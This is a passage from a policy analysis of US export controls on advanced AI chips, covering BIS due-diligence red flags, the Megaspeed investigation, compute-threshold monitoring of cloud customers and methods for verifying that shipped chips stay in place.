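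Company C is hard for a cloud operator to classify. Two Chinese firms together own most of it, but it may have no parent because neither holds a majority alone. The due-diligence duty in BIS's remote-access rule would require C to disclose both shareholdings. The operator would then have to decide whether they amount to control, and BIS has not published a percentage threshold for deciding this.

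The Affiliates Rule is suspended through 10 January 2027. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the new date matches the extension of the trade arrangement between the United States and China. The rule will return automatically unless BIS acts again. Dechert adds that it also covers affiliates of companies on BIS's list of military end users and of certain parties under financial sanctions.

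So in early December 2026, company C can buy chips without a licence if nothing else about the sale requires one. A seller who knows that C will pass the chips to one of its listed shareholders still needs a licence. Servers often take months to arrive, so an order signed in December could need a licence by the time it ships. A sensible distributor will therefore calculate now how much of C its listed shareholders own. The rule may affect few sales. BIS estimated in 2025 that a year's suspension would save 245 licence applications across all kinds of goods, but that figure leaves out sellers who would have dropped the customer instead of applying.

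### Whether the order makes sense

Once the distributor has established who the buyer is, it asks whether such a buyer would plausibly want 200 of these servers. Most of the eleven red flags in BIS's May 2025 guidance help answer this question.

Several red flags concern addresses. The buyer may give a home address for an order far too large for personal use, or an address that turns out to be a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. Its address may match, or nearly match, that of a company on a US list. The installation site may be unknown, or the buyer may refuse to disclose where its parent company is headquartered. Other red flags concern the business itself. The company may have almost no presence online, or its English website may differ suspiciously from the version in another language. The recipient named on the shipping papers may be a freight forwarder or a bank, neither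 of which has an obvious use for a large number of AI chips. Another red flag is a purchaser in a country for which the chips already need a licence.

Two of the flags concern purchasing history. One applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and the other to customers that did but have bought significantly more since. Demand for AI chips has soared since 2022, so together these flags must cover most of the world's buyers. They don't help the seller tell suspicious customers from ordinary ones, but they do require it to ask nearly everyone for an explanation, which may have been BIS's intention.

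The remaining two concern data centres. One is that the data centre cannot confirm it has the electricity, cooling and space for the equipment. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 200 of them need about 2 megawatts, excluding cooling. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that it can run the servers and that the buyer is authorised to operate there, and to confirm the statement through a visit or an independent auditor. This check is among the harder ones to fake, because an accomplice has to control a building with enough power, or bribe somebody who does. It does not show that the servers will stay there.

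The other arises if a customer that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. For such customers, BIS also suggests a signed statement that they are not giving anyone access to advanced chips to train AI models on behalf of companies from restricted countries. The remote-access rule covers running finished models as well as training them, so if a seller still uses the 2025 wording, an operator could truthfully sign it while renting out enough computing power to need a licence.

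The guidance also recommends additional scrutiny for data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of these servers, another threshold that now looks too high. At 10 kilowatts each, that is about 1,000 servers with a combined TPP of 128 million, more than ten times the 12 million at which the remote-access control begins. A site with 1 megawatt of servers can now exceed that limit if restricted customers use all of it.

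After these checks, the distributor has four options. It can accept the order if the evidence is consistent and no licence requirement applies, and it should then keep the evidence. It can ask for more evidence, as it must if there is a red flag. It can apply to BIS for a licence if the buyer proves to have a Chinese parent, or if the distributor knows that a restricted customer will use too much of the capacity. Or it can refuse the order. Distributors may undervalue applying for a licence, which allows US officials to consult intelligence that no company has. Refusal is quicker, but the buyer can then try another distributor, and BIS's guidance includes no arrangement for sellers to warn one another.

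### How firms carry out these checks in practice

A seller can follow the whole procedure and still end up relying on company documents, so much depends on how carefully the firms that set up companies check their own clients. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in a field experiment, which they describe in *Global Shell Games* (2014).

Researchers posed by email as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep their ownership confidential. They sent more than 7,400 requests to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that form companies for clients. International anti-money-laundering standards call for such a firm to establish who will really own the company, typically from a certified copy of a passport. The researchers randomly varied the emails, so that some appeared to come from ordinary businesspeople in low-risk countries, while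 others had details that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Because the variation was random, they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording of the email.

In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents at all. The rest asked for proper documents or refused the business, so at most about half of the firms that answered met the standards. Firms in tax havens did better than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for more before handing over a company. The results are more than a decade old, and many countries have since created registers of companies' owners. Even so, a certificate of incorporation may show little more than that someone paid to register a company.

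Mentioning the international rules on identification in the emails did not make firms more likely to follow them. This suggests that the notice about KYC guidance that suppliers must now give data centres will probably change little by itself. When the sender offered to pay extra for confidentiality, firms asked for certified documents much less often. A shell company might sell for about a thousand dollars. A distributor with an order for 200 servers has far more to gain from not asking for documents, but also far more to lose if BIS finds out.

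### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became one of Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia chips and is now under investigation in the United States. It denies wrongdoing, and the authorities have disclosed no charges. Its history shows how each check might perform on a real customer.

Megaspeed was incorporated in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, a Chinese video game developer, according to Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips*. It later turned to cloud computing. BIS's guidance suggests that sellers check when a customer was incorporated and be more cautious if the date is after October 2022. Megaspeed would have passed that check, but a seller would have had more reason for caution after asking whether it had bought advanced chips before October 2022, or why a game developer suddenly needed billions of dollars' worth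 of them.

Megaspeed's accounts would also have given a seller reason to insist on knowing who funded its chip purchases. AP reports, citing Singapore's corporate records, that the company's total assets grew roughly 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, and that its revenue rose from nothing to more than $294 million. That implies starting assets of about $33 million. The money to buy the chips clearly did not come from past sales, though fast growth is common among AI cloud companies and does not prove anything improper.

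Business Today relays a CNN report that Singapore records show some of the funding came from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, but do not show how much it invested, what share it received or whether it had any control. Those details would matter under the rules, because a small stake would not make Alibaba the ultimate parent, while a large loan might give it control without appearing in the list of shareholders.

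The public record is also unclear about who ran the company. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was a director from March to November 2023, Business Today reports. When US officials visited in June 2025, they interviewed her, then the company's chief executive, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. A seller relying on the register of directors would have missed her for more than a year and a half. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls her the controlling shareholder, while most other reports describe her only as a former executive.

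The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after finding signs that chips might be going to China. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Mint, citing a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reports that in June BIS officials and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. A "no sell" list works only if server makers and distributors follow it too.

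In October 2025, Nvidia told reporters that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small commercial cloud business of a kind that US rules allowed. In December 2025, Megaspeed said there was no evidence of illicit exports. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company said it had also cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its export controls. These statements do not necessarily contradict the suspicions, which also concern Chinese companies' remote use of the chips, and a chip count would not settle that question. Whether such rentals broke US law at the time is also in dispute.

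Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible export-control violations in 2025. The United States added Megaspeed, its parent company and several related firms to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November 2026, according to *Megaspeed*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. By then Nvidia had been refusing to sell to the company for 17 months. During those months, a distributor that screened Megaspeed's name against the list would have found no match. Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The department may have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect during a criminal investigation, but other sellers were left without warning.

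Ownership percentages can reveal little about a customer, as in the case of MSFusion, one of the blacklisted firms. AFP reports that it bought land for a data centre in Johor and belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed and says the companies are separate and independent. If that is true, the Affiliates Rule would not have restricted MSFusion even if it had been in force, so BIS had to list it by name.

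AFP also found in corporate papers that MSFusion and Megaspeed share a director, Tan Yong Pong, who is Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive. MSFusion has the same company secretary and registered address in Johor as two Megaspeed subsidiaries. The address and the secretary are weak evidence, because one firm of company secretaries may serve hundreds of unconnected clients from its own office. A shared director who runs one of the companies is much stronger evidence. It would justify asking who appoints the rest of MSFusion's board and who paid for the land, though it does not prove that Megaspeed controls MSFusion.

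Customer checks are poorly suited to investigating the kind of allegations that made Megaspeed famous in November 2026. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, and news organisations reported that she had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China denies the espionage claims. MeriTalk reports that CNN described disagreement among US officials over the evidence, and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy. Jensen Huang acknowledged infidelities but did not confirm an affair with her. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

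The Justice Department did not formally investigate Huang before his reinstatement, according to a report based on unnamed sources and carried by The Korea Times, *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Officials relied on their investigations of Megaspeed and another Nvidia customer. Nvidia was not a target of those investigations and supplied documents and interviews. Officials found no evidence that Huang had knowingly transferred sensitive technology to China or acted as its agent. The investigations continue, so that view may change. Nvidia has said it has no reason to believe anyone compromised its secrets or national security.

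Only a government could tell a seller that a customer's executive was suspected of spying. Commercial databases would not contain that information, and governments are often reluctant to reveal what they know. The Korea Times reports that the FBI gave Nvidia's leaders at least two briefings on Chinese espionage tactics, but it is unclear whether either dealt specifically with Alice Huang or whether Jensen Huang attended.

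Sellers usually guard against personal relationships between their managers and customers by requiring managers to disclose them and to take no part in decisions about those customers. This safeguard depends on the manager's honesty. It is hardest to apply to a chief executive, because subordinates may hesitate to refuse a customer they believe he favours. Nothing published so far shows that this happened at Nvidia, which stopped selling to Megaspeed while Jensen Huang was in charge.

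## Checking who uses rented computing power

Counting Megaspeed's chips could not show whether Chinese companies were using them remotely. Evidence of remote use would be in billing records, contracts and network logs, which belong to whoever rents out the machines. A cloud operator can use these records to keep checking a customer long after the customer opens an account.

### What an operator can see

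An operator can learn about a customer's computing use from billing records, without opening the customer's files. It bills by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so it knows how many chips of each type a customer has and for how long. Heim and Egan point out in their 2023 submission to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that customers rarely share an AI chip. The operator can therefore assign every chip-hour to one account and calculate the most computing the customer could have done. The bill doesn't show whether the customer spent those hours on one large model or fifty small ones.

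How a customer wants its chips connected is more informative, because training a large model requires much faster links between chips than running a finished one. During training, thousands of chips work on the same model at once and constantly exchange results. When a finished model answers users' questions, each copy runs on a small group of chips, and the copies can be in different cities. Customers usually specify the links they need when they order. In 2023, according to Heim and Egan, anyone who wanted more than 512 chips generally had to negotiate with the operator, because chips were scarce.

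The operator's network equipment records how much data moves and where it goes, even if nobody can read the data. Training produces heavy, rhythmic traffic among the chips and relatively little traffic to the outside world. A model in public use sends a steady stream of replies to many different internet addresses, usually with less traffic at night. In what they called early research, Heim and Egan proposed using these patterns to spot training runs on tens of thousands of chips. The patterns are probably less reliable for a customer with 800 chips, since many ordinary companies rent that many. Developers also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed. The network traffic from these attempts looks more like that of a model in public use than that of earlier training methods.

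The operator also knows who pays and where people log in from. If a company in Shenzhen pays a Singaporean customer's invoices, or the customer's engineers all connect from Hangzhou, the operator should ask why. Log-in addresses are weaker evidence, because anyone can use a virtual private network (VPN) to make a connection appear to come from another country. Operators also have to watch for customers from restricted countries other than China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Cambodia, Iraq, Lebanon and Venezuela among them, so an operator in Thailand has to consider customers across the border in Cambodia.

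None of this shows the purpose of a job. The operator can ask, but Heim and Egan concede that the answer is hard to verify. Some operators also sell "confidential" computing, which technically prevents them from seeing what the customer is doing. This makes it hard to check whether a customer qualifies for the remote-access rule's exception for commercial recommender systems. Network traffic may show that a retailer is training something, but probably not whether the result will only rank products. Katten reports that a supplier relying on the exception must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made. Even if those details are accurate, the supplier could be wrong about what the software does. The firm also found a statement in the rule's preamble that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. This seems to contradict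 the exception, so Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

The operator also can't identify a reseller's clients if the reseller wants to hide them. All the activity appears under the reseller's account, the payments come from the reseller, and the users may log in through the reseller's own system. A reseller in Singapore with 2,000 busy chips looks like one customer to the operator, whether it has two hundred clients or just one. Traffic might give a hint, since 2,000 chips that all exchange data in step are probably working for a single client.

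### The proposal to check customers by quantity

The idea of deciding which customers to check by how much computing power they use comes largely from policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who set it out in October 2023 in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed from banking, where large transactions get more attention than small ones. Their submission to BIS two months later applied the scheme to export controls.

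Under the scheme, a cloud provider counts each customer's chip-hours as they accumulate, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold must pass a KYC check or lose its access. The provider verifies the customer's identity, its beneficial owners and its key personnel, watches for fraud, and reports to the government. It refuses to provide computing above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List. Heim and Egan advised against refusing all Chinese companies, at least at that stage.

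They took their threshold, 10²⁶ operations to train one model, from an executive order that President Biden had signed that October. They calculated that a run of that size would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million, so only a handful of developers would come near it. For all other customers, providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing each region of the world had contracted. A sharp rise in small Chinese jobs might mean that somebody was splitting up a large one, or that Chinese developers were sending their small jobs abroad to free chips at home for training.

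The executive order also told the department to propose that American providers report foreign customers who train large models, and the department included this in its draft customer-identification rule of January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) expanded the scheme into a broader role for cloud providers, who would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing, and act against those who broke the rules. It argued that providers could estimate a job's type and how much computing it used from information they mostly already had.

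Like the 2023 scheme, BIS's remote-access rule uses a computing-power threshold to decide when an operator needs permission, but it differs in nearly every other way. It applies to data centres outside the United States and sets a far lower threshold. The customer's headquarters and ultimate parent also matter, whether or not the customer is on the Entity List.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832. This agrees with Nvidia's specifications, which give a peak of 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). At that figure, it takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million. With eight chips per server, that means 95 servers, compared with 94 if the TPP is rounded to 16,000 per chip.

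A B200, from Nvidia's next generation, peaks at 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. An operator can provide up to 333 of them and stay below the threshold. Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72, and five racks exceed the threshold. As chips get faster, operators reach the same threshold with less equipment.

Dividing the TPP by 16 gives the chips' peak speed in sixteen-bit operations, which are commonly used for training. For 758 H100s, this is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Heim and Egan assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of the peak. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the customer could therefore carry out roughly 2.3 × 10²⁴ training operations (7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶).

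The table compares this with some known models. OpenAI and Meta published the figures for their own models. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an estimate based on the model's reported size and training data. It uses the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data.

| Model or limit | Training operations | Time on 758 H100s at 40% of peak |
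|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 4 years |
| Threshold in the 2023 executive order | 10²⁶ | About 10½ years |

The BIS threshold is low compared with the computing that leading laboratories use, but a customer just below it could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in a few months. DeepSeek-V3 was the basis for R1, the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. Better methods also let developers do more with the same computing each year.

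Because TPP ignores time, a restricted company can rent 700 H100s for a year and carry out about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the 90-day figure, without crossing the threshold. Renting 10,000 for one day crosses it, although they can perform only about 3.4 × 10²³ operations in that time. Heim and Egan's running count would rank the year-long rental higher. BIS's approach has a practical advantage, because an operator knows how many chips it is about to rent out but learns how many operations a customer has used only as the total mounts up. The BIS threshold also applies in the same way whether the customer is training a model or running one.

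### Ways round the threshold

A customer could most simply get round the rule by splitting the work among unrelated operators, whose totals the rule does not appear to combine. But if it rented 700 H100s from a data centre that had only 1,000, its 70 percent share would mean a licence was needed under BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement. To avoid that requirement while renting 700 chips from each operator, the customer would need data centres with at least 1,400 H100s each.

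No operator could detect the split alone, because each would see a customer below the limit. Heim and Egan expected this from banking, where criminals break up a large payment to avoid a report. They suggested that operators compare their near-threshold customers through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties only the names on both their lists. An operator would then learn that a customer was also renting heavily elsewhere. The method would fail if the company used a different subsidiary with each operator, unless the operators compared ultimate parent companies. The remote-access rule does not seem to provide for any such exchange, and operators that set one up themselves would have to be careful about competition law.

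It is also unclear whether an operator should combine the computing power of several restricted customers at one site. Three unrelated Chinese firms with 300 H100s each have about 4.7 million TPP apiece, but 14.2 million together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that the rule does not clearly resolve this. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single company and recommends tracking computing power for each customer group. The rule refers to "companies", which suggests a combined total, and a cautious operator will probably use one. Its Chinese customers would then share a single allowance, and a small order from the third could require the operator to get a licence for all of them.

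The rule covers access through intermediaries, so it still applies when an operator rents through a reseller, but the operator will find it much harder to establish who is using its computing power. Katten warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country. It recommends contracts that forbid resale and use by restricted companies, and that let the operator audit, suspend or terminate the account. An operator that does allow resale could ask the reseller for the name and parent company of every sizeable client. The reseller may well refuse, because its business depends on that client list and the operator is a potential competitor. In that case, an outside auditor could inspect the list on the operator's behalf.

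A Chinese company gains little by renting computing power through its Singaporean subsidiary, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Spinning the subsidiary off might work better, but data centres must ask about ownership and control so that companies do not avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to a BIS explanation quoted in the National Law Review. If a Beijing start-up has no Chinese corporate owner and its founders move its headquarters to Singapore, the rule may not restrict it, even if its shareholders are Chinese citizens.

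A restricted company can also pay somebody else to train a model, without ever logging in itself. Operators cannot tell from network activity whether a laboratory is training a model for itself or for a client in Shanghai. In May 2025 BIS treated such training for others as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. It warned that a foreign company doing the training could be added to the Entity List if the model might support those uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The preamble to the November rule covers much more, including a customer that merely provides a model to a restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators and their customers may both have to amend their contracts to find out who benefits.

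Read literally, the preamble seems to require a licence for some openly published models. If a French laboratory trains a model on 5,000 rented H100s and puts the weights online, it provides the model to everyone, including every company in China. BIS is very unlikely to have meant to require a licence for that, but the wording quoted by the law firms makes no exception.

Finally, the customer can rent computing power in the United States, which the rule does not cover. This gap makes some sense, because the US government can supervise an operator in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor.

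### Chinese companies that rented abroad

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train a model and take it home. If each server had eight H100s, the total was about 38 million TPP, more than three times the present threshold. Monitoring based on logs of internet traffic would miss training data carried in on hard drives.

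In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for a data centre in Jakarta. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use them. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total roughly 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

Most lawyers at the time would probably have considered both arrangements lawful. Exporters did not need a licence just to send the chips to Malaysia or Indonesia, and BIS's old advice that renting out computing capacity was outside the EAR still stood. The May 2025 guidance made training for Chinese companies a reason for suspicion but did not generally prohibit it. However, as BIS now describes the 2023 requirement, the exporter needed a licence if the Chinese company was the main user of the data centre. Whether that applied to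 either deal depends on how much of each site's capacity the Chinese company used.

Such rentals mattered most to China's leading developers. Pak (2026) interviewed Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, for the NPR radio report *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*. Triolo said that some Chinese firms made do with a mix of older Nvidia chips and domestic ones. This would not work for companies competing at the cutting edge, he said, but they could rent the chips they needed abroad.

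Nvidia set its own limit shortly before the rule appeared. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November 2026 the company told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. This roughly matches the primary-use test that BIS reads into the 2023 requirement. For a large site, it is much weaker than the BIS threshold of 12 million TPP. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's limit, though those chips would total more than six times the BIS threshold.

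### Objections to monitoring

Companies that train models keep valuable secrets on rented machines and do not want the operator to see them. Heim and Egan reply that the operator needs only information it already has, such as chip-hours and the type of cluster, and never the customer's code or data. That answers the concern well for a scheme that measures how much computing customers use, but it is a poor defence of the remote-access rule, under which operators may have to ask whom their customers work for. A start-up that doesn't mind its cloud operator counting chips may still refuse to hand over its client list, particularly if the operator also sells AI models.

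Operators' first commercial objection is likely to be cost. Banks and other financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. Heim and Egan quote this figure to argue that their own scheme would be much cheaper. They say that banks must check every customer, whereas very few customers will ever train a model with 10²⁶ operations, and those that do can afford the paperwork. This argument is much weaker at 12 million TPP. At the price they assumed, $5 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $8 million for 90 days, which a well-funded start-up can pay. The operator can check most customers' headquarters and parent companies cheaply, but finding out what those customers do for other people is expensive.

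Some operators may say that they investigate large customers anyway, because they wouldn't give a stranger access to thousands of scarce chips. Heim and Egan accept that this is usual, but note that companies have sometimes done no more than the law requires, and that directors' duty to make profits encourages this. An operator checking for its own purposes mainly wants to know whether the customer will pay, and a state-backed company in Beijing may easily pass that test.

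Customers may also move to operators who ask fewer questions. Heim and Egan took this risk seriously because the rules they were writing about would have applied to American providers but not to their foreign competitors. They wanted the United States to agree on common checks with countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore. BIS has partly addressed the problem by attaching its conditions to the chips, so a customer cannot escape them by moving from an American operator in Johor to a Malaysian one nearby, if both comply. The customer can still go to an operator that uses Chinese chips or ignores the rule.

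### Whether to allow supervised renting

The first argument for letting Chinese companies rent computing power under supervision is that an operator can end a rental the same day, while a chip in Shenzhen keeps working whatever happens between the two governments. Heim and Egan add that renting gives the United States some information about who is using large amounts of computing power. They think a ban would take business from American providers, push China to develop its own technology and send customers to less regulated places.

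BIS's policy on sales to China strengthens this argument. Since January 2026, according to the Federal Register, it has considered licences to ship chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100. If BIS is willing to let a Chinese company own such chips in Shanghai, it is hard to see why the company should not be allowed to rent them in Malaysia, where a foreign operator can cut off its access.

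The main objection is that cutting off a customer's access does not recover what it has already made with the chips, such as a trained model it has copied to its own machines. Controlling those 300 servers in Malaysia would have been worthwhile before or during the training, but almost useless afterwards. Supervision also depends on operators being willing to report their customers. Heim and Egan had American cloud providers in mind, but many of the disputed data centres are in Southeast Asia and belong to companies that built them for Chinese customers and have the least reason to report a good client.

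Heim and Egan also argued for patience in 2023 because existing models had not been shown to pose risks serious enough for strong restrictions, and the United States could widen the controls once such risks became significant. Models have become far more capable in the three years since, so somebody who accepted their reasoning then could reasonably support a much lower threshold today.

Much of the disagreement is about what Chinese companies would do instead of renting. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the new rule will raise the cost of advanced chips for Chinese AI firms and slow their innovation, but called the strict controls "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, who get the home market to themselves. Triolo said that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's products and that domestic makers have been unable to meet demand, though this could start to change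 in 2027. If those makers already sell everything they can produce, more customers would do little for them in the short run except raise prices, and the restriction would mostly hurt Chinese AI developers. The argument for allowing rentals becomes stronger if Chinese factories catch up, because customers turned away would then help fund a rival industry. But China's government wants domestic chips in any case, so allowing rentals may delay that industry less than supporters of rentals hope.

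BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, so it could approve some with conditions. A licence could confine a Chinese customer to a particular cluster, forbid resale and require the operator to report chip-hours every month. These conditions would make more sense for a Chinese company that wants to run a finished model for users in Southeast Asia than for one that wants to train a new model. If BIS withdrew the licence, the service would stop, but a company that had finished training would keep its model.

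## Confirming that chips arrive and stay in place

Servers can end up in China even if the customer was honest about its identity, owners and plans when it ordered them. A distributor may divert them on the way, an employee may steal them, or the customer may run short of money and sell them. Smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China, according to Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The export papers for the shipment to the third country may be accurate, so someone has to keep track of the hardware after it arrives.

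BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* is the most detailed published model for confirming that chips arrive and stay in place. It set the conditions for the Data Center VEU programme, which BIS repealed in November 2026. BIS could still write similar terms into an individual licence, and a supplier could put them in a contract.

### From the factory to the rack

Under the VEU conditions, the operator and the chip supplier had to agree on a shipment security plan. They had to use vetted carriers, protect the chips against theft and tampering, and keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who holds the chips and of each handover. If a pallet disappears between the port and the data centre, the record should show who had it last. The operator was responsible for the chips in transit and had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days, which seems long given that a stolen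 pallet could reach Shenzhen in less than a week.

A chain of custody relies on the honesty of the people who sign it. Investigators can check it by putting a tracking device in the shipment without telling the carrier. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers.

When the servers arrive, the operator inspects and counts them and compares their serial numbers with the supplier's list. The serial number on a server's case is the easiest to read but the least useful, because someone could remove all eight chips and leave the case. The chips have their own electronic identifiers, which the operator can read only when the server is switched on. The supplier should keep its own copy of the list so that nobody can hide a missing chip by deleting its entry.

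Next, the operator has to show that it has installed the machines. Photographs of full racks are weak evidence. The supplier learns more if it chooses a test job, watches the servers run it, and compares the site's electricity use with the roughly 2 megawatts that 200 of these servers need. A customer may have an innocent reason to keep servers in their boxes, such as a late electricity connection, but boxed servers are the easiest to move. The VEU conditions required operators to report chips they had received but not yet installed.

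### Inventories and inspections

Every February and August, a VEU operator had to report to BIS on its chips at each facility. The report had to cover chips the operator had bought, moved, transferred to others and installed, as well as those it no longer had because of loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. BIS could check whether the numbers added up. For example, if an operator has bought 10,000 chips, installed 9,600 and put 250 in storage, it should be able to document what happened to the other 150. The operator had to keep its records for five years and let BIS audit the records and the buildings.

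An account like this is still the operator's own claim, so someone else has to inspect the machines. Government inspectors can compare what they see with intelligence reports, but BIS has few inspectors abroad. Private auditors are easier to find, though the operator usually chooses and pays them. The chip designer knows the hardware best but wants to keep selling to the customer. Nvidia says it will continue to verify after shipment that its products are still at customers' sites. It visited Megaspeed's sites and reported finding a permitted business, but such visits can cover only the sites that the visitors know about.

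### What a sample of 100 chips can reveal

An inspector rarely has time to examine every chip, but a random sample can reveal that even a small share is missing. Suppose an operator has bought 10,000 chips and 200 of them, or 2 percent, are missing. A chip picked at random has a 98 percent chance of being there, so the probability that all the chips in a sample of 100 are there is about 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. The inspector therefore has about an 87 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. A sample of 150 raises this to about 95 percent.

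The chance that a sample includes at least one missing chip depends mostly on the share of chips missing and very little on the size of the site. If 2 percent of 100,000 chips are missing, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 87 percent of the time. If only 20 of 10,000 chips are missing, the probability for a sample of the same size falls to 18 percent.

The chance of detecting missing chips also depends on how the inspector picks the 100 chips. A smuggler is likely to take whole servers, so 200 missing chips probably means 25 missing servers out of 1,250. An inspector who saves time by checking all eight chips in each of 13 servers covers 104 chips but has only about a 23 percent chance of picking a missing server. Checking one chip in each of 100 servers takes more walking but raises the chance to about 88 percent.

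These figures assume that the inspector picks at random and recognises every gap, and a dishonest operator can make both assumptions false. With two weeks' notice, it can borrow 25 servers from another site and return them after the visit. It can steer the inspector to a row of racks with no servers missing. If it shows sealed boxes, the inspector can check only the labels. It can also put an H100's label on an older chip, or fill the gaps with non-working replicas, as US prosecutors allege that smugglers did in the Supermicro case. If replicas fool the inspector nine times out of ten, the 87 percent chance of detection falls to 18 percent. If they always fool the inspector, it falls to zero, however large the sample.

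The inspector can fix most of these problems by arriving with little or no notice and choosing the sample on the spot from the supplier's list of everything it shipped. Comparing serial numbers across sites, or visiting several sites on the same day, makes it harder to show the same server twice. Running a demanding computation on each sampled chip exposes replicas and most older chips.

The best remedy is to give each chip a cryptographic identity. The maker puts a secret key inside the chip and keeps a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector verifies the signature with the public key. A replica can't produce the signature, and relabeling a chip doesn't change its key. Software can run this check on all 10,000 chips quickly, so the inspector doesn't need to sample if every chip supports it. The inspector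 still has to confirm that the replies come from chips in the building and not from chips elsewhere on the network.

Even when a chip is really missing, the reason may be innocent, because AI chips often fail. During 54 days of training its Llama 3.1 405B model on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 148 unexpected interruptions caused by faulty GPUs. An inspector who finds an empty slot therefore needs to see a repair record that matches the missing chip.

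### Resale, repair and disposal

Repairs give a smuggler a plausible reason to remove a chip from the site. An operator could report a working chip as faulty, obtain a replacement and sell the original. The supplier can prevent this by sending the replacement only after receiving the old chip and checking its identity.

The VEU conditions required end-of-life procedures that outsiders could verify. A discarded chip still has value, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing banned Nvidia chips. A certificate of destruction is convincing only if it identifies each chip and comes from someone who saw it destroyed.

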